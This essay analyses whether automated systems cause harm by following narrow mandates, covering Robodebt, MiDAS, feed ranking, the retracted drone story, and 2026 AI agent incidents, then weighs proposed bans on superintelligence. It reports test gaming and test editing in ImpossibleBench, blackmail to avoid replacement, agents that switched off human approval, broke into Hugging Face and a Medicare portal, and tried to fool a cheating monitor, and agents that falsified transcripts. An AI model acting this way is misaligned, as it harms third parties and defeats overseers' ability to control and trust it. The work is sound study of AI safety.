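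Michigan had already tried something similar with unemployment insurance. The recession had left its unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to an explainer by the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013 the agency began letting a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide on its own who had committed fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' records, sent people questions about any discrepancy, treated a missing or unsatisfactory answer as fraud, and automatically imposed large fines. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reported that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person check the conclusions.

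MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 per cent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate probably does not apply to all the cases, because InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says it refers to findings made without human review. The article also says the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings. At a 93 per cent error rate, this suggests that the review covered about 22,000 cases.

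At least about two in five of the fraud findings made by Michigan's automated unemployment system were false. The state auditor found that only 8 per cent of appeals upheld a finding of fraud, though innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that many of the accused never had the chance to appeal because the agency had not notified them properly.

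In a statement carried in Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*, Democrats in the state legislature said that families had missed rent payments, lost their homes or gone bankrupt, but they did not say how many. Some of the accused sued in 2015, which led to a $20 million settlement. In State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the attorney general called it fair compensation. The AI Incident Database records that MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people, of whom about 8,100 were eligible for a payment. The settlement came to roughly $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees, and a court did not approve it until January 2024.

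Whether these systems did what they were told depends on how one describes the instruction. MiDAS failed badly if Michigan told it to find fraud, but succeeded if the instruction was to accuse anyone who could not explain a discrepancy. The second kind of description would also cover every software bug, because a computer always follows its code, so it needs a limit. Averaging was the policy, not a programmer's mistake, and the government kept it through several inquiries and many tribunal decisions against it.

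The computer divided correctly in Robodebt, so the fault lay in the rule and in the officials who kept it. In Michigan the rule was also bad, but officials made the harm much worse by removing the people who might have noticed that most of the accusations were false. On this reading, both systems did mass harm by fulfilling a narrow mandate.

Robodebt and MiDAS each applied one crude rule to a great many people, though, and neither was an optimiser searching for ways to raise a score. A more capable system that read each payslip would have done less harm. The two cases are therefore good evidence that machines can hurt people on a large scale by following rules literally, but we can learn little from them about what happens when the machines become more capable.

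### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies use optimisers to rank posts and videos. These systems predict which ones will hold a user's attention and show those first. They are clearly good at achieving this narrow goal, but the question is how else they affect users.

Facebook's role in Myanmar is the most serious example. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred. The company admitted it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

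The investigators' finding does not show that the ranking was to blame. People linked to the army had secretly run pages that spread propaganda, which is misuse, and Facebook had employed far too few moderators who could read Burmese. Amnesty International goes further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's algorithms amplified the hatred. That is plausible, since posts that make people angry also hold their attention. But it is very hard to tell how much of the violence would have happened if Facebook had shown the newest posts first.

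Researchers have had more success with smaller questions. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked. The study thus measured the gap between a proxy objective and the real goal among ordinary users.

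In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of more than 1,000 users of X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, users' feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect users' feelings, but the researchers moved hostile posts deliberately, so it does not measure the effect of ranking by engagement. It also does not show that a shift this small leads to violence.

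The claim that YouTube's recommender turns people into extremists is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked people's browsing and found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views. Many of them subscribed to those channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such channels to anyone else. However, the data come from 2020, after YouTube had changed its system to recommend less of this material, so the study cannot rule out that the earlier version radicalized people. The question remains open, although the Brookings essay treats it as settled.

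### The drone that turned on its operator

The drone in the Brookings essay appears to come from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave in London in May 2023. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the event, published a summary, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the relevant passage. According to the summary, a drone's task in a simulated test was to destroy missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each attack. The drone's training had rewarded it for destroying the sites. When the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator.

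Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the sequel Hamilton added, in which the trainers took away points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to give it orders.

None of this happened, even in simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traced the story to the Society's summary, to which the Society had added a correction on 2 June. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated, according to the longer text of the correction in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023). The Air Force said people had taken his remarks out of context, according to Silicon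 UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*.

People understandably believed Hamilton, because he had said on stage, "We were training it in simulation", as DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* records. More than two years after the correction, the Brookings essay still claimed that military simulations suggest drones may disable communication links that interfere with a mission. The essay doesn't name a simulation, and its example closely matches the tower in Hamilton's story.

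The story is a thought experiment that makes the same point about penalties as Russell's coffee robot. Hamilton thought the outcome so plausible that nobody needed to test it. He may be right, but an untested story is an argument rather than evidence. It is also not a clear example of a system doing exactly what it was told, because a drone that attacks after its operator has refused permission is disobeying an order.

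### How the harm ended

In the flash crash, people had little chance to intervene in the way Wiener thought necessary, because the worst of the fall took seconds. The exchange relied on an automatic safeguard instead. The Australian and Michigan governments could have switched off their systems at any time, but Michigan's ran for nearly two years and Australia's for more than four, while people who knew the results were wrong could not get officials to listen.

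These cases support the claim that a narrow rule can do mass harm when a government or company applies it to enough people. People gave the systems their reach and could take it away. None of the systems tried to gain more access or stop anyone from switching it off, and none came close to threatening human survival. That is reassuring about systems of this kind, but it doesn't show what would happen with an agent that did resist.

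| Case | Mandate | Fulfilled as written? | Scale of harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Sell 75,000 contracts at 9 per cent of recent volume | Yes, but its share of the blame is in dispute | Hundreds of billions of dollars in share value vanished, then mostly returned within minutes | Probably an automatic five-second pause; exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades |
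| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Bill people whose averaged income suggests an overpayment | Yes, but the rule itself was unlawful | More than 400,000 people and A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts; families gave evidence of suicides | The government ended the scheme after years of legal challenges |
| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Find fraud wherever claimants could not explain a discrepancy | Yes, if that was the instruction; no, if it was to find real fraud | About 40,000 people accused, more than 20,000 findings confirmed false | The state ended the automatic findings, then reviewed cases and paid refunds |
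| Facebook in Myanmar, 2017 | Show people what will hold their attention | Probably, but the army also misused the platform | More than 700,000 people fled; the ranking's share is unknown | Facebook removed army leaders' accounts in 2018, after the worst of the violence |
| YouTube's recommendations | Keep people watching | Probably | In dispute | YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 |
| Drone and operator, 2023 | Destroy missile sites | It never happened | None | A correction |

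## What AI agents do when a goal meets a limit

In 2026, AI agents built on language models sought access that nobody had given them. Either they did so while obeying every instruction, which is the danger Wiener described, or they broke explicit limits to reach a score. By contrast, the Robodebt computer never tried to obtain more tax records, and the selling program in the flash crash never tried to stop the exchange from pausing trade.

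To tell these apart, one needs the agent's exact instructions. News reports seldom include them, but experimenters write their own.

### Tests that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives AI agents programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Each task has a written description of what the code should do and a set of tests that check the code. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the description. For instance, if the right answer to one test is 4, the altered test accepts only 5. In another version, they kept the correct test and added the false one, so no ordinary program could pass both. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

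Among tasks taken from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of those with one altered test and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles with one altered test, it cheated on only 2.9 per cent. Some agents edited the tests. Others obeyed the rule against editing them but wrote code that recognised each test and returned the answer needed to pass, breaking the instruction to follow the description.

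How often the agents cheated depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. The loosest prompt told them to follow the description and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so an agent that cheated still followed half of its instructions. A slightly stricter prompt dropped the demand to pass the tests, yet GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated on more than 85 per cent of the puzzles with contradictory tests. When the strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

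The strictest prompt comes close to telling an agent that an honest failure is fine. With that prompt, GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating on the puzzles, so loose instructions seem to have caused the cheating there. But on the software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the tasks under a similarly strict prompt, and on 66 per cent under a looser one. Loose instructions do not explain the cheating under the strict prompt, which probably comes from training, since developers often reward coding models for passing tests.

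Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents end a task by asking for a human helped more. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. The option made much less difference to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models date from 2025, and only a score was at stake.

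### Blackmail and a simulated attack

Anthropic tested models in higher-stakes situations in its "Agentic Misalignment" experiments (2025), parts of which appear in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). In the best-known scenario, a model handling a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Models from every major developer in the experiments showed some willingness to commit blackmail or corporate espionage or, in extreme scenarios, to take actions that could kill someone. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials.

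In the control conditions, where the company's plans did not conflict with the model's goal and nobody meant to replace it, the models did not blackmail the executive. Either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement was enough for some models to resort to blackmail. Some of Anthropic's models did so even when their replacement would pursue the same goal, so the assigned goal can't be the whole explanation.

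Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other options. The rates therefore show what models may do under that constraint, not how often they would do it in ordinary use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It tested the model in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking) switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will later install. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside Astra's task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs.

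This gap could reflect a difference in skill rather than in willingness to attack. If both models had tried in 40 per cent of runs, for example, Astra would have succeeded in about three-quarters of its attempts and Sol in about one-sixth. OpenAI considers Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by the software security company Socket, describes a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra set off 34 serious warnings and Sol 73. In one of its 34 cases, Astra switched off a requirement for human approval.

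Thirty-four warnings is about one in 1,600 tasks. A single user would rarely see one, but a million tasks would produce more than 600. A model that breaks limits less often than its predecessor may still do more damage each time, because it is better at completing tasks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began with a test that many agents had no legitimate way to pass. ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model in the company's tests. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The company switched off some of its safeguards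 to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but since May, agents in training had been leaving one another notes in a shared store of software. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the store, and investigators found that somebody had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had a new message board.

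METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. By the following afternoon about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face.

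The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that the attackers were its own agents.

The impossible tasks seem to have started the discussions on the board. Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents also had very large budgets, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the board.

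### A limit treated as part of the score

Claims about what the agents knew or wanted are based on the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Words like "believed" are therefore partly shorthand, though that reasoning was often blunt.

The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag without using the flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also inspect their records for cheating, so they spent days trying to fool that check.

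That was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. METR analysed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven sought access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 sought solutions or other agents' records. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR used AI to sort the motives and did not have time to check the results closely.

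These agents looked for a way to appear to have kept to the restriction. An agent that took the restriction seriously would have reported that the task was impossible, and one that wanted only the flag would have submitted it without trying to appear compliant. These agents treated the limit as one more thing the scorer might check, which means they were pursuing a pass mark, a case of reward hacking in which they breached stated limits.

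The attack therefore meets only one of the three conditions for perfect execution, a narrow mandate. The agents broke an explicit instruction, and they would not have attacked Hugging Face if they had obeyed it. The harm also did not come from success. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and they had learned little about it from the break-in.

The agents could state the limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack.

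Neither obedience nor the pursuit of a score explains some of what the agents did. Agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks to learn something for the others. One agreed to a test that might crash it permanently, and its record stops right afterwards. Omohundro's chess robot would not have taken that risk. Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose, but nobody had told them to help one another. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from training in which models had learned to work together through an official tool. That makes these agents look a little like the video game agent that kept running to the right after the coin had moved.

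OpenAI's review of its training also found what may be the best example of perfect execution in the affair. An agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a timestamp of noon on 22 April 2025, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took full control of its machine and changed the time. This met the instruction, apparently without breaking any rule the agent had received, and the training process rewarded it. Such probing became more common during part of the training of the model behind most of the attack, so rewarding perfect execution in training may have led to the habit that later caused the breach.

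However, only OpenAI has examined that history. The terms of METR's inquiry excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR also had to rely heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the records. According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to check whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

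### The Medicare portal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, but the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 was working on an ordinary research question. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to find information about public spending on medicines, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent tried a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

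An Australian government health portal refused some of an OpenAI agent's requests. The Ukrainian site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, relaying Reuters, quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent met clear barriers and did not accept the refusal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote new files to an internal server. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

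This case is harder to classify than the attack on Hugging Face. The mandate was narrow, but the known limit came from the website, not from the person who set the task. If OpenAI told the agent only to find some figures, the agent did not disobey OpenAI by forcing its way in. Any human researcher would have understood that the request did not cover breaking into a government server, but a narrow mandate leaves such conditions unstated.

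Still, the agent broke somebody's rule, which disqualifies the case, just as the gym's booking limit disqualified Andrew's extra classes. It is also unclear whether the agent found its answer. But making agents more obedient to their users would not prevent a repeat unless the agents also respected other people's refusals.

Wiener also required that people learn of a problem in time, and they did not. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later, while searching for misbehaviour by its models. It told Australia on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox. The Australian government had not detected the breach itself and is still checking whether the agent affected three other agencies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also show delays and worries within the government.

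### Other tests that reached real targets

On 28 July the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to CyberScoop. It had been testing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents invented identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain open-source software.

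None of the Mythos 5 runs in which agents took such actions reached its goal. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, attributes this to alert people, the platform's defences and agents running out of budget. These runs therefore fail the test of perfect execution, whatever the agents' instructions were.

Two days after AISI noticed the traffic, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Bzh.life also gives a secondhand account of Google's Gemini entering the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's dates.

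Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, found the case closest to simple obedience. In a test involving a fictional company, agents that had internet access by mistake broke into a real website with the same name. If their orders were to attack the company of that name and omitted only that it was fictional, they did as they were told, and a more obedient agent might have done the same.

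| Case | Did the agents reach the stated goal? | Whose limit did they break? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not by 13 July | OpenAI's, and Hugging Face's | Agents copied private code and data |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | The Australian government's | Agent saw non-public statistics and file names |
| AISI's July tests | Not in Mythos 5's runs | GitHub's terms of service, at least | None that AISI knew of |
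| Anthropic's tests | Unclear | The three organisations' | Three break-ins; a malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Irregular's test | Possibly | The real website's | A break-in at one website |

### Confirmation, disobedience or carelessness

People who think the incidents confirm the old argument can point to the agents' single-mindedness. According to IT Brief UK, AISI explained that its agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. These agents had a small goal, so their behavior supports Bostrom's prediction that agents with almost any goal would seek resources, a part of the argument that the bottle factory could not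 illustrate.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and for the attack on Hugging Face that is right, because the agents broke a limit in their instructions. The attack is therefore not an example of a machine following orders too well. A better-written goal would not have helped much, because the agents were already working around the one they had. In ImpossibleBench, allowing models to give up helped a good deal, at least for OpenAI's models.

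Other observers see careless testing. Willison noted that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble or failed to act on them. OpenAI's own preliminary experiments suggest that the set-up mattered, since giving agents the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents use could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

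Carelessness is not a full explanation, because the Medicare agent was not taking a hacking test, and the models in ImpossibleBench cheated without any lapse in security. Even after a hundredfold reduction, customers could see more cases than the testers did if they run far more than a hundred times as many agents.

### What the incidents leave uncounted

Nobody has reported an injury from any of these incidents. The known damage is stolen code and data, compromised systems and cleanup work, which falls far short of mass harm.

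It is hard to judge how representative these cases are. Most came from tests designed to push models to their limits, with safeguards off and, at OpenAI, budgets far beyond those available to customers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and METR traced about 1,200 to the main message board. All this makes agents look worse than they would in ordinary use.

Self-reporting by developers may make AI agents look better than they are. Most of these cases are public because a developer looked for them and chose to disclose them, and the Medicare breach went unnoticed until OpenAI searched its records. Such records may be unreliable too. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These were small, obvious attempts to fool the automated scorer, not people, but METR acknowledged that it might have missed subtler ones.

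The AI Incident Database, which recorded the MiDAS case, collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The number of entries can rise because agents misbehave more, because more people use them, or because journalists cover them more. Nobody records the millions of tasks that went well, so the database cannot show how often agents fail. Its entries also depend heavily on press coverage, which seldom includes the agent's exact instructions. Without those instructions, a reader cannot tell whether an agent obeyed too literally or disobeyed.

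## The case for prohibiting autonomous AI

By September 2026, legislators were responding to the incidents. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced a bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, citing the agents that had worked together at OpenAI to get round the company's restrictions. A British MP introduced another bill five days later. Part of the attraction of a ban is that an agent nobody has built can't do harm, whether by following a bad instruction too well or by breaking a good one.

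People use "ban autonomous AI" to refer to several different proposals. Some would forbid software that companies already sell, while others would forbid only machines that may never exist.

### What each proposal would forbid

Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing agents that can write and run code beyond constraints set in advance. Adewumi and colleagues oppose AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They say they are not against autonomous AI in general, but they reject any time limit on their position because they think some of their arguments will never expire. Both papers are position statements, not draft laws.

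*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, Science, 2024) argues that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that the resources needed to build them should be controlled. Such an agent prefers one plan to another because it expects that plan to serve its goal better over a long period. The proposal does not cover agents that plan only a few hours ahead.

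The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he objects to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Under suitable rules, he would allow self-driving cars, which are autonomous but do only one job, and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, which are highly intelligent but narrow. To stop companies from combining all three properties, he proposes capping computing power, with a suggested limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model.

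His institute also organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. One signatory wrote in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, that more than 800 other prominent figures had signed. The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) calls for a similar prohibition and would also forbid designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

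The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a wider ban that included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The change of wording matters because existing models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks.

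The pause would apply more widely. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 used about twice that many in 2022. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

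ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by the campaign group behind the British bill, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. An individual who intentionally or recklessly developed one could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft also binds the Crown, so the government could not build one either. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes almost the same definition from the bill as introduced.

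In October 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called for a recall of open-ended agents with internet access. His proposal would apply to agents already in use.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Whom it would bind | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run code beyond preset constraints | Developers | No date |
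| Adewumi and colleagues | AI that sets its own objectives without responsible oversight | Developers | Never |
| Cohen and colleagues | Highly capable long-term planning agents | Developers, and suppliers of the necessary resources | No date; the reason lasts as long as safe testing is impossible |
| Aguirre | Systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | Developers and operators of very large computing systems | No date |
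| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Everyone, through governments | After scientific consensus and public support |
| American bill: ban | Superintelligence and its "precursor characteristics" | Any person or organisation | Never |
| American bill: pause | Training, changing or releasing advanced AI | Developers above 10²⁵ operations | When the new department has staff and rules |
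| British bill | AI able to overpower the state; automated AI research | Any person or organisation, and the Crown | Meant to last |
| Marcus | Open-ended agents with internet access | Companies that supply them | A recall normally ends when the maker fixes the fault |

None of these is law. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what form AI legislation will take. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the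 House. With 56 senators and about 259 representatives, the Democrats would need 11 votes from outside the party in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

The British bill's prospects are worse. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government is exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was due its second reading on 13 November but was unlikely to get much further, because bills from individual members rarely become law.

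### Goals that nobody can complete

One argument for a ban follows from the argument about narrow goals. If every goal leaves something out, and a strong enough optimiser destroys whatever its goal leaves out, then wording the goal better will not make the machine safe, and the remaining option is not to build it.

This argument also assumes that people could not correct the goal in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular correction works in their model if the agent moves slowly enough and does not interfere with it. So the argument supports banning systems too capable for people to correct, roughly the systems that Cohen and colleagues, Aguirre and the superintelligence bills target. It gives little support to banning everything at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because an agent can write and run its own code without taking anything from anyone if its task is small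 and it has no use for more resources.

The argument fits the ban proposed by Adewumi and colleagues even less well, since that ban would not cover Bostrom's paperclip maker. None of the proposals would have stopped Robodebt or MiDAS, which had almost no autonomy but hurt far more people than any AI agent is known to have hurt.

Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced the British bill, takes the missing premise for granted. In an article for PoliticsHome, he writes that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists", and that it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. Gallow and Thorstad showed that the theorems on instrumental goals do not establish this. But Sobel doesn't need so strong a claim to justify a ban, because people ban things that are merely likely to go very badly, and a modest probability may be enough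 if the loss is large and permanent.

### Agents that nobody can safely test

Cohen and colleagues argue that safety testing, the way regulators usually deal with a dangerous product, fails for a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent because a test will probably be either dangerous or uninformative.

Suppose inspectors want to know whether an agent would seize a company's servers if it could. If they give it a real opportunity, the test itself could cause the harm they fear. If they use a sealed-off imitation, an agent that recognises the imitation may behave well until it gets out. Behaving well during a test would barely set back such an agent's goal, and may gain it years of freedom to pursue that goal.

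Even without deception, testing for rare disasters takes many trials. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a disaster, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident only that its disaster rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tasks without a disaster. That may be feasible for software. But the calculation assumes that the agent acts the same way after the test as during it. If it doesn't, inspectors might learn nothing from the test about what it will do later. Adewumi and colleagues make a similar point about models that appear helpful while pursuing other aims, whose hidden behaviour may surface only after deployment.

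The Hugging Face attack illustrates both halves of the dilemma, since the test reached a real company and the agents worked hard to look compliant. But it is also a reason not to apply the argument to today's agents, because ordinary precautions might have contained the agents involved and METR could learn a good deal from their written reasoning. The argument supports better containment for agents like these and a ban on agents that can hide their behaviour well enough to defeat an investigation like METR's.

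Nobody knows how far off such agents are, and if the argument is right, testing is not a reliable way to find out. Cohen and colleagues would therefore base the prohibition partly on the resources used to build an agent, not only on its test results.

Their argument raises a problem for the October 2025 statement, which allows the prohibition to end once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. If tests are dangerous or uninformative, scientists would have to reach agreement some other way, perhaps through mathematical proof or by examining the system's internal workings. If neither is possible, the temporary prohibition would be permanent in practice, which some signatories might welcome.

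### A loss that nobody can undo

LeCun compared badly chosen objectives to the early jetliners that lost their wings. Engineers studied the wreckage and built better aircraft. People who want to ban superintelligence reply that this method works only if somebody survives the failure. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the American bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and thinks people should not take that risk, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

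Delaying autonomous AI is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh the benefits lost by waiting. Let *L* be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and *c* the benefit lost in each year of delay. A delay of *T* years is then worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than *cT*/*L*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Mondaq, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. If ten years of research could halve a risk of 10 per cent, the delay would be worthwhile as long as *L* was more than 200 times *c*. That condition is easy to meet if *L* includes the lives of everyone on earth.

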